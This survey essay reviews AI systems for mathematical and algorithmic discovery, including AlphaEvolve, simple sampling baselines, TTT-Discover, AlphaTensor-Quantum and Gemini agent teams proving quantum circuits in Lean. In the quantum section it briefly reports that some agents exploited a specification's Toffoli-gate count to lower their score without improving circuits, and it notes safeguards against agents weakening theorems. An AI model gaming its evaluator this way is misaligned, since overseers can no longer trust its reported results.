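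Both the model and the search therefore matter on these problems, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The team ran each version only three times. Because it combined the results for several targets, such as different matrix sizes, a part that is essential for a few targets could look the same as one that helps a little on all of them. The experiment also can't show how well a much simpler method would do for the same money.

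AlphaEvolve's code is private, so outside researchers mostly test open systems with a similar design. OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve closely. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer programs by rejecting near copies and learning which of several language models to call. A weakness in either system is only indirect evidence about AlphaEvolve.

### Repeated sampling on a $20 budget

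*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Repeated sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model some of those that ran without errors, chosen at random, and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour programs with high scores, so it lacks the selection step that defines evolutionary search.

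All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same short problem descriptions and a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows five of the nine problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's figures only for reference, because AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
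| Few sums, many differences (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Flatness of a sum (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so another run might have changed some of these results. Poor handling of ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the results, because one of its developers helped with the runs.

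None of the methods with a $20 budget came close to the kissing number record. That may explain why these results seem to contradict AlphaEvolve's own tests, which included kissing numbers. Selection probably matters more when a good answer takes a long series of improvements than when a capable model can write a decent optimiser in one attempt.

The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit.

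Gideoni and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt could matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and several expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. When two systems use different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the prompts rather than the search methods.

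How people set up the problem made an even larger difference. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. All three $20 methods then reached 0.3482, a gain roughly 20 times as large as the first.

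A budget of $20 is small, but there is some evidence from larger ones. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by George Tsoukalas and others, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers, in which a very simple program search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements. Each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) generated 25,600 programs per problem with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On the minimum overlap problem, repeated sampling reached 0.380906, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 and OpenEvolve's 0.380965. On two related problems about sums, OpenEvolve beat repeated sampling, even though many of its answers were cut off because its long prompts left too little room for them.

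Repeated sampling sometimes matches evolutionary search on the same budget, but not always. When it does, the result comes mostly from the model, the evaluator and the way people set up the problem.

### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens during the search. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks with five language models. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

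The most common edits changed numerical settings, such as a step size or the number of attempts. Edits that changed the structure of the algorithm or made it more efficient were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times those of other edits. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether ordinary tuning could replace the later rounds. They took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only the numbers in them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier trials to choose the next one. They allowed 24 trials per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, the run ended at 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of it reached 0.886.

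On the mathematical tasks, the later rounds of evolution seem to be an inefficient way to tune numbers. But the tuned programs already contained the changes from the earlier rounds, so their results don't show that tuning could replace the entire search.

Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 record-breaking programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program scored 76 per cent as high as the original. Their conclusion that the gains are broadly reproducible is too strong, because each prompt includes an earlier program that may already have scored higher than that.

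On the programming-contest tasks, programs that scored better on the public tests used during the search sometimes did worse on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems improved their public scores but not their private ones on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

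### Agents that run their own experiments

In most evolutionary systems, the model writes a program from a single prompt and can't run anything first. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results before it answers. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts three such agents inside an evolutionary search, where they work in parallel and exchange their best programs. Each agent can run up to ten experiments before submitting a program to the evaluator. A control version is the same except that it has no experiments.

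One task was online bin packing, the problem FunSearch had worked on in 2023. The agents saw only a description of how the item sizes were distributed, not the test items themselves. In one run, an agent generated 400 lists of items and studied where the best-fit rule wastes space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for the smallest item, accounted for 58 per cent of the waste.

The agent then estimated U(L), the amount of space a bin with L units free would end up wasting. Putting an item of size s into that bin changes the expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the agent's new rule chose the bin with the largest reduction. The agent tuned the rule on its own lists before submitting anything. Its first submission cut the number of extra bins from 6.6 to 5.4 per cent of the lower bound.

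The table shows averages over five runs on the hidden test lists. The percentages count extra bins, so lower is better, and the cost is for one run.

| Language model | Agents with experiments | Agents without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% ($1.08) | 5.5% ($0.42) | 5.7% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% ($4.48) | 6.3% ($0.56) | 5.5% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% ($3.69) | 6.0% ($0.34) | 6.1% ($1.10) |

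At equal cost, the agents with experiments did better than OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen, and about the same with GLM. They also had the best average results with all three models on the second task, scheduling jobs on factory machines. The agents without experiments were never significantly better or worse than OpenEvolve. So the long conversation made little difference by itself, and the gain came from being able to test ideas.

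On this problem, better models seem to have greatly reduced the number of programs a search needs without improving its result much. On a standard set of lists, the rules from OpenEvolve and from the agents without experiments used 5.0 to 5.6 per cent extra bins, close to the 5.3 per cent of FunSearch's rule. FunSearch typically generated about a million programs in a search, whereas the newer runs evaluated at most 180. Experiments brought the extra bins down to between 2.9 and 4.1 per cent.

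These agents still work inside an evolutionary search, so bin packing doesn't show whether a coding agent could do as well alone. A test on 12 equation-finding problems gives better evidence, because it included SR-Scientist, a single agent that can analyse data and keeps a list of its earlier equations. Peng and colleagues' method found the right structure for 11 equations at a total cost of $6.54, while SR-Scientist found six for $6.59. Without experiments, their method also found only six, and the cost rose to $12.12. Each method had only one run per problem, and SR-Scientist differs in other ways too, but the result suggests that several agents sharing programs can outperform a single agent at the same cost.

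Yu and Yang (2026), in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, let coding agents rewrite their own instructions during the search. The task was to redesign part of a neural network so that it could handle more examples at once than it had seen in training. Two runs with evolving instructions ended with almost the same low error. Of two runs with fixed instructions, one nearly reached that error and the other stalled. Giving the agents the best instructions from a finished run didn't help, perhaps because those instructions suited the end of a search better than the beginning. Yu and Yang call continuous evolution "indispensable", which is much too strong a conclusion from two runs per version on one task.

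### Training the model on the problem itself

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve the model's prompts but don't change the model itself. TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training), built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains the model during the search. It starts with gpt-oss-120b, and a run takes 50 training steps on a single problem and costs about $500. In each step, the model writes 64 programs from each of eight starting solutions, an evaluator scores all 512, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model.

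Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. TTT-Discover, like AlphaTensor, favours the best results instead. It gives a program with score R the weight

w = exp(βR) / (average of exp(βR) over programs from the same starting solution)

Training makes programs with a weight above 1 more likely and those with a weight below 1 less likely. Suppose three programs score 1, 2 and 3. A method that compares each score with the average would make the third program more likely and the first less likely, and would leave the second alone. With β set to 2, the weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so only the best program becomes more likely. The system adjusts β during training, and a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original state.

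TTT-Discover chooses starting solutions with a rule adapted from AlphaZero's tree search. The rule favours solutions that have led to at least one very good program and solutions that TTT-Discover has rarely tried.

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier results and with repeated sampling from the same model. In the "peak of a sum" problem, two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution on a fixed interval, and the goal is to choose that distribution so that the highest point of their sum's distribution is as low as possible. TriMul is a calculation used in AlphaFold, and the table gives its running time in microseconds on two graphics chips.

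| Problem | Best earlier result | Repeated sampling | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Peak of a sum (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Flatness of a sum (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 chip (lower) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

Training mattered little for minimum overlap, where repeated sampling had already passed AlphaEvolve's result. It seems to have mattered a great deal for TriMul, where repeated sampling didn't reach half the speed of the best human code. But TTT-Discover also builds on its earlier solutions, while repeated sampling starts from scratch every time, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of reusing solutions.

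Outsiders checked some of these results. The mathematician Davide Torlo confirmed that the new bounds are easy to verify from the published functions. The TriMul times come from the competition's official leaderboard. The competition's organisers judged that the code used a similar strategy to the best human entries but carried it out better, and warned that the code's low-precision numbers could cause errors in full-scale use. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did not clearly beat the best human entry.

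Training can make up for some of a smaller model's disadvantage in general ability. With Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 for the peak of a sum, where lower is better. This was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's first result of 1.50530, which used much larger Gemini models, but worse than its later result of 1.50317. The larger model still did better on all three mathematical problems.

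TTT-Discover partly returns to the approach of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, because it learns from its own attempts at one problem and has to train again for the next. But it starts from a general model that can already write code, so nobody has to design a network or a set of moves for each kind of problem. The user mainly supplies a description and an evaluator.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A small one, Qwen3-8B, suggests changes to the program, and a much larger one writes the code. Training only the small model on the problem cost about 58 per cent less than training a 120-billion-parameter model directly and gave a similar score.

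The method was tested on packing irregular pieces into a box, with a perfect fit scoring 100. The systems it was compared with included CORAL, a group of coding agents that share their earlier attempts.

| Search method | Model that writes the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | GLM-5.2 | 78.36 |
| CORAL | GLM-5.2 | 83.80 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 83.72 |
| Trained guide | gpt-oss-120b | 83.19 |
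| Trained guide | GLM-5.2 | 91.89 |
| Best human program | – | 89.10 |

Changing the model that writes the code from gpt-oss-120b to GLM-5.2 raised the trained guide's score by 8.7 points. With GLM-5.2 writing the code, the trained guide scored 8.1 points higher than CORAL. The model and the search therefore seem to matter about equally on this task. But the budgets were not equal, since Jiang and colleagues allowed OpenEvolve 500 rounds and CORAL 12 hours, while their own settings allow for 3,840 programs.

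The method's advantage was tiny on two of the other three tasks. It beat the best earlier score on a planning contest by less than 0.1 per cent, and its TriMul code took 1,129 microseconds, compared with 1,131 for the best earlier method under the same conditions.

### Proofs without an evolutionary search

General models can now attempt theorem proving, which the FunSearch paper had ruled out. The models write proofs in Lean, which accepts or rejects each one. Lean still serves as an evaluator, but its result doesn't show which of two failed proofs is closer to being right, so that judgment has to come from the model.

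Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* argues that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. But a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed or what they cost.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had chosen them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Each system had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, solved two problems (3 per cent).

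Two solutions, at a cost of at most $20,400, is a low success rate, but specialists had failed to solve these problems. The result can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's 20 per cent rate of new records, because AlphaEvolve only had to improve on a known value, often only slightly, while these systems had to solve the problem outright. By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI.

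OpenAI had announced ten further results from Astra on 1 August, before the model's release. According to Quanta Magazine, three of them solved problems posed by Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the results came with Lean proofs but that none had yet been peer reviewed. Lean removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the answer is important.

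Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

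## Quantum circuits: AlphaTensor-Quantum and teams of Gemini agents

Lean can also check programs that nobody can run. Many useful quantum programs would need thousands of reliable quantum bits, far more than today's machines have, and ordinary computers can't simulate them. Google DeepMind has tried to reduce the computing resources such programs need, first with a specialised successor to AlphaTensor and then, in November 2026, with teams of Gemini agents.

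### Why T gates are expensive

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, with a number attached to each possibility. A quantum circuit is a list of operations, called gates, on a set of qubits. The CNOT gate, for example, flips one qubit if another is 1. The T gate leaves 0 alone and multiplies the number attached to 1 by e^(iπ/4), which shifts its phase by 45 degrees. Phases determine which possibilities reinforce each other and which cancel.

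Physical qubits make frequent errors, so large calculations will need logical qubits. A logical qubit spreads its information over many physical ones, which lets the machine detect and correct errors. Clifford gates, which include CNOT, are fairly easy to run on logical qubits. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind, usually the T gate. Each T gate uses up a specially prepared state that takes a lot of work to make. In *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) estimated that a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources, measured in qubits and time, of a CNOT between neighbouring qubits.

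### Removing T gates as a tensor game

AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Ruiz and colleagues also described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, takes a circuit and looks for an equivalent one with fewer T gates. In a circuit made only of CNOT and T gates, each T gate acts on a value that depends on whether an odd number of certain input qubits are 1. A list u of 0s and 1s records which inputs those are. For a T gate that depends on the first two of three qubits, u is (1, 1, 0). Adding up the cubes for all R of the T gates, modulo 2, gives the circuit's signature tensor:

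T = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ u⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ u⁽ᴿ⁾

Two of these circuits with the same signature tensor do the same thing, apart from Clifford gates, so a shorter sum gives a circuit with fewer T gates. In the simplest case, two T gates have the same list, and their cubes cancel modulo 2. This matches the circuit, where two T gates in a row make a Clifford gate.

AlphaTensor-Quantum plays AlphaTensor's game with a symmetric tensor, so a move needs one list instead of three. This cuts the number of possible moves for N qubits from 2³ᴺ to 2ᴺ. Its network, designed for symmetric tensors, runs about four times as fast as AlphaTensor's with 30 qubits and uses a third of the memory. AlphaTensor-Quantum could handle tensors with 72 entries along each side, compared with 25 for the largest matrix product on which AlphaTensor trained.

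The team also had to add knowledge that the tensor doesn't contain. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Building it directly takes seven T gates, but a known technique called a gadget uses extra qubits and measurements to reduce this number to the equivalent of two. When seven moves in a row form a Toffoli gate, the game therefore adds 4 points for the last move instead of subtracting 1. The first six moves lose 6 points, so the whole group loses 2.

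AlphaTensor-Quantum had more help with gadgets than Ruiz and colleagues suggest. They write that it gets no information about gadgets apart from the reward, but they also planted gadget patterns in about 90 per cent of its synthetic training examples.

### Results against earlier optimisers

The team tested AlphaTensor-Quantum on 35 standard circuits, first without gadgets because the earlier optimisers didn't use them. On the 28 circuits it could handle whole, it beat the best earlier result on 17 and matched it on the other 11. All the large savings were in circuits for multiplication in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements and are important in cryptography. The other nine improvements saved one to four T gates each.

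The remaining seven circuits grew beyond 60 qubits during preparation, so the team split them and optimised the pieces separately. AlphaTensor-Quantum then won on two, tied on one and lost on four.

| Circuit | Best earlier optimiser | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Original, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-field multiplication, 5 bits | 84 | 59 | 50 | 26 |
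| Finite-field multiplication, 10 bits | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| Modular reduction | 55 | 51 | 34 | 22 |
| 8-bit adder (split) | 129 | 139 | 114 | 94 |
| Grover search (split) | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

The last two columns count each Toffoli gate as two T gates, so comparing them with the earlier optimisers would be unfair. With this counting, even the original 10-bit multiplication circuit has a lower T count than the best earlier optimiser achieved.

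The finite-field circuits are also the most interesting result. The originals used about m² Toffoli gates to multiply m-bit elements, while the number in the new ones grew roughly as m^1.58. That is the growth rate of Karatsuba's method, a well-known algorithm for ordinary computers. Ruiz and colleagues knew of no published quantum circuit for this task that grew more slowly than m². A system for simplifying circuits had, in effect, found a different algorithm. (It needed a modified version of the game that completed Toffoli gates automatically.)

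On other tasks, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the best human designs. For example, it halved the number of Toffoli gates in an adder from 2004, matching a 2018 design that relied on a new measurement technique. The 2004 circuit didn't use that technique, and nobody had described the technique to the system. Optimising the addition circuits took about eight hours. The experiments used an average of 3,600 actors, each on its own TPU, far more computing power than earlier optimisers needed.

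These results show that AlphaTensor's approach can work on problems other than matrix multiplication. But the new problem still had to be a tensor decomposition, and extending the approach took another research project, with a new network, rewards and training data. Seven of the 13 authors had worked on AlphaTensor, and four others came from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum or the University of Amsterdam. The code is public, and *Reusability Report* (2025) covers its use on general quantum circuits.

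### A proof in place of a test run

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI used general models on problems where the algorithm itself could change (*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, 2026). Describing the state of n qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers, so no ordinary computer can test a general circuit with thousands of qubits. The researchers therefore required a proof in Lean that each circuit works.

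Each problem has a specification with blanks for the circuit, the number of extra qubits, the cost and two proofs. One proof must show that the circuit does the task accurately enough, and the other that its cost is no higher than claimed. For most of the problems, the cost is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. Every accepted circuit has a proven cost, so the agents also have a score to improve.

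Because the agents could edit their own files, they could have weakened a theorem or added a convenient assumption. So a separate program checked every submission against a frozen copy of the specification.

This doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification itself. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates to lower the count without improving the circuit, so the researchers had to revise the specification. They anticipated another loophole in a task about the energy levels of an enzyme. If the specification had covered only the lowest level, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning the known answer, so they required one circuit to work for every level in a certain range. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which the proof of correctness and the proof of resource use refer to different implementations.

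### How the teams worked together

Each researcher ran a separate team of agents, which could be a single agent or a hierarchy with specialists for circuit design, error analysis and proofs. The large runs used a model called Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers gave the agents general instructions to reduce the resources the circuits needed, but no ideas for particular problems. The agents could run simulations and numerical optimisation.

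The teams shared a wiki containing the best verified circuit for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. A new circuit normally had to use at least 5 per cent fewer resources to enter the wiki, so that teams didn't have to keep adapting to tiny changes. One note proving that a shortcut couldn't work stopped two proposals from other teams.

Every four hours, the teams also met in an online forum to criticise one another's unproven ideas. The largest single saving in a simulation of a light-sensitive molecule, 34 per cent, began as one team's proposal at such a meeting. Another team refined it and proved that it worked.

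Shirobokov and colleagues traced each improvement in the three scientific simulations to the source of its main idea. On average, 61 per cent of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24 per cent from the meetings and 15 per cent from the wiki. But the share from other teams ranged from 13 to 63 per cent, and many proofs combined ideas from several sources. The figures also don't measure how well each team would have done alone, since it might have found some of the same ideas itself.

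### What the agents found

| Task | Cost before | Cost after | Logical qubits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 5,650 to 4,338 | 11.8 times |
| Light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 6,198 to 6,033 | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 481 to 333 | 2.49 times |
| Arcsine | At least 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | 245 to 100 | 290 times |

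The fifth task was Grover search, which finds marked items in an unsorted list. The measure was the expected number of query rounds, each of which could include several queries. The agents reduced this number by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the marked items and up to 1.22 for finding any one of them. When there was only one marked item, they matched the best known method.

The fusion task simulates a fast helium nucleus passing through hydrogen fuel, with 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. The simulation advances in steps, and the number of steps depends on the strongest interactions the circuit has to allow for. The baseline circuit, from a 2024 paper, allows for crowds of electrons that can't exist, because the Pauli exclusion principle lets at most two electrons occupy the same point.

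The agents' circuit moves the electrons onto a grid of positions. For the short-range interactions, it replaces a quantity that would keep growing with the number of electrons, n, with

cos(πn/2)

For zero, one and two electrons, the cosine is 1, 0 and −1, which is the same as 1 − n. For three or more it gives the wrong value, but the agents proved that real electrons can't reach those numbers. Since the cosine never goes above 1 or below −1, the circuit no longer has to allow for stronger interactions. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

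This was possible because the specification required correct results only for states that electrons can occupy. For the light-sensitive molecule, the researchers matched the baseline by requiring correct results for every state, which ruled out this kind of shortcut.

The main saving for the enzyme came from giving each term in the calculation its own qubit instead of storing the term's number in binary. Earlier researchers had found this slightly worse than the standard method and suggested mixing the two. The agents showed how to make a mixture work. The comparison is careful because Shirobokov and colleagues first roughly halved the published resource estimate by adding other people's later improvements. Without that step, they could have claimed about a fivefold reduction.

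The arcsine figure needs more caution because its baseline dates from 2018. The researchers note that a newer square-root circuit could cut the baseline's resource use by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the gain to roughly 100-fold. But the baseline is also less accurate than the new circuit, so an equally accurate version would need more resources.

Formal proof also contributed little to that figure. The agents began with arcsine circuits built from a restricted set of gates, which ordinary computers can test in seconds. The preprint gives two different costs for the best circuit from this stage, 415,200 and 498,168. Even the higher one is about 217 times lower than the baseline. Proofs then let the agents use gates that are hard to test, and the final circuit's cost was 11 to 26 per cent lower, depending on which of the two earlier costs is right.

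Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific simulations are far too large for the first error-corrected quantum computers. Those computers may be able to run about a million operations, while one run of the fusion circuit takes about 106 billion T gates, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. The resource measure also leaves out qubit layout and the details of error correction. For the light-sensitive molecule, a Lean proof guarantees that suitable settings exist for more than three million rotations, but nobody has computed them, and the same is true of the baseline.

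### Why the gains can't be ranked

The two projects share no benchmark. They come closest in quantum chemistry, where AlphaTensor-Quantum worked on small parts of a circuit for simulating the molecule FeMoco, while the Gemini agents worked on complete simulations of other systems. AlphaTensor-Quantum ignored the number of qubits and counted a Toffoli gate as two T gates, whereas the 2026 study counted it as four.

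The comparisons also use different baselines. AlphaTensor-Quantum halved the adder relative to an old design, but only matched the best one available. The fusion figure compares a new design with the strongest published estimate the researchers used. A reduction of 11.8 times therefore doesn't show that Gemini agents are better at removing T gates. A direct test would run the agents on the 35 standard circuits, or AlphaTensor-Quantum on small parts of the agents' circuits.

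The agents could replace the simulation method as well as simplify a circuit. AlphaTensor-Quantum can't make a change like the one in the fusion task, because its starting tensor fixes what the circuit must do on every state, including states that real electrons never occupy.

Both projects depended on specialists. For AlphaTensor-Quantum, they built their knowledge into the game and the network. For the Gemini agents, they put it into the specifications and a new Lean library for quantum programs, which they created because existing verification tools didn't suit the mathematics. Two of the 25 authors, Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, were also lead authors on the papers that provided the fusion and enzyme baselines. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), the researchers attribute the results to their knowledge of quantum algorithms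 and the design of the agent teams.

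## Whether specialised discovery has been absorbed into general models

The Gemini agents used a general model but needed quantum specialists as much as AlphaTensor-Quantum did. A discovery system can be general in one part and specialised in another, so it helps to look at the parts separately.

| System | Proposer | Search | Evaluator | Training | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Specialised network for tensors | General tree search, adapted to tensors | Specialised | Specialised: synthetic puzzles and its own games | Game, network, permitted coefficients, synthetic data |
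| AlphaDev | Specialised network for assembly code | General tree search | Specialised | Specialised: its own games | Game, network, permitted instructions, tests |
| FunSearch | General code model | General evolutionary search | Specialised | General | Fixed program around one function, evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | General Gemini models | General evolutionary search | Specialised | General | Starting program, problem description, evaluator, often hints |
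| Problem-trained models (TTT-Discover) | General model, adapted during the run | General rule for reusing good solutions | Specialised | General, then specialised | Problem description, evaluator |
| Gemini agent teams | General Gemini model | General: experiments, shared notes and meetings | General proof checker with a specialised specification | General | Specification, Lean library, baseline circuits |

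AlphaTensor was not entirely specialised, since its tree search came from a program for board games. The largest change came with FunSearch, which replaced a network trained for one kind of problem with a model trained on all kinds of code. Evaluators have changed much less. Lean can check proofs in any area of mathematics, but specialists still had to write a specification for each of the agents' quantum tasks. TTT-Discover has even returned to training on a single problem.

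### Replacement, tool-making and combination

Absorption could mean that a general model does the task alone, that it writes the specialised solver, or that it works inside a search framework that people have adapted to the problem.

The claim that general models have replaced specialised discovery systems has the least support. The closest case is repeated sampling, which sometimes matched evolutionary search on the same budget but still needed an evaluator to pick the best program. GPT-4 shortened a human-written sorting routine, but the person prompting it already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra's two Erdős proofs are more impressive, but they don't show replacement because neither AlphaTensor nor AlphaDev was built to prove theorems.

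FunSearch sometimes gets undeserved credit for replacing specialised discovery. It improved lower bounds for the cap set problem but did not solve it, and the largest cap set in eight dimensions is still unknown. Chen and Jiang (2026) nevertheless write in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that it solved the problem by connecting distant fields. The AI critic Gary Marcus is closer to the truth in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, where he points out that people had to write special code for each problem.

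That makes FunSearch the clearest case of combination. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) imagines replacing FunSearch's language model with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability. FunSearch would still prompt the AI only for another version of one function, so the AI would have no chance to state the answer or prove it.

The model did make the search much faster. According to figures Davis obtained, FunSearch's best run on a large admissible set started 1,161 points below the optimum and was 468 points below it after 840 calls to the model. A version with hand-written random edits needed more than a million programs to get within 800 points of the optimum.

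The best evidence for tool-making is AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, where Gemini revised a numerical solver that then found the schemes. Wagner (2025), in *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML*, lists tool-making as one of two main uses for searching with a language model, alongside finding constructions that have short descriptions. In the matrix case, though, people supplied a standard solver to begin with, so it is generous to say that Gemini wrote the solver.

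The resulting tools can be narrower than the specialised systems they compete with. One AlphaTensor agent handled every combination of matrix dimensions up to 5, whereas AlphaEvolve's program for the Ramsey number R(3,13) didn't seem to work on other Ramsey numbers. Tool-making therefore still involves specialised search, but it makes specialised programs easy enough to write that each can be used for one problem and then discarded.

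TTT-Discover, the Gemini agent teams and some work outside Google also combine general models with specialised methods. In *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), people and AI agents try to reduce the computing resources needed for a step in Shor's algorithm, which a large enough quantum computer could use to break common digital signatures. The agents are off-the-shelf and have no training for the task, which the paper contrasts with trained optimisers such as AlphaTensor-Quantum. People steer the agents, and a public leaderboard ranks the results.

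### The case for absorption

AlphaEvolve has worked in far more fields than AlphaTensor or AlphaDev. Kohli lists disaster prediction, molecular simulation and neuroscience as well as DNA sequencing and power grids. Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on artificial scientists at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, discussed this breadth in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. He said that most earlier successes of AI in science, including AlphaFold, used a learning algorithm hand-crafted for the task. He called AlphaEvolve the first successful demonstration of new discoveries with general-purpose language models. (FunSearch came earlier, but its model specialised in code.)

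FunSearch had worked on only four problems when DeepMind announced it, and Davis thought it reasonable to ask whether it would work on any others. In his 2025 note, he says the range of AlphaEvolve's successes clearly settles that question, though he is sceptical of much else.

General methods usually take less work to set up too. Most of AlphaEvolve's first mathematical experiments took hours to prepare, while adapting AlphaTensor to quantum circuits took a research project. But a general method can still be hard to reuse, as Google's in-house specialists found with AlphaEvolve. Jordan Ellenberg, who co-wrote the FunSearch paper, told Davis that it took serious work to turn FunSearch into something mathematicians could use in practice.

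General systems also benefit from work unrelated to discovery. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli explains that a Gemini model with a better understanding of code wastes fewer proposals, because more of them are real attempts at the task. AlphaTensor benefits from faster chips, but otherwise improves only if somebody works on it. The bin-packing results suggest a limit to the general systems' advantage, since newer models that ran no experiments of their own didn't clearly improve on FunSearch's rule.

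### Where specialised methods still lead

Flip-graph searches have produced several of the current matrix multiplication records, and Yu's search of a small family of graphs beat AlphaEvolve's bound for R(4,20) by 15. These results are good evidence that general models have not absorbed specialised search. They give little reason to build another AlphaTensor, though, because the methods rely on detailed knowledge of their problems and use no trained network. Specialised learned systems now compete with general models, which take less work to move to a new problem, and with hand-built programs, which often need far less computing.

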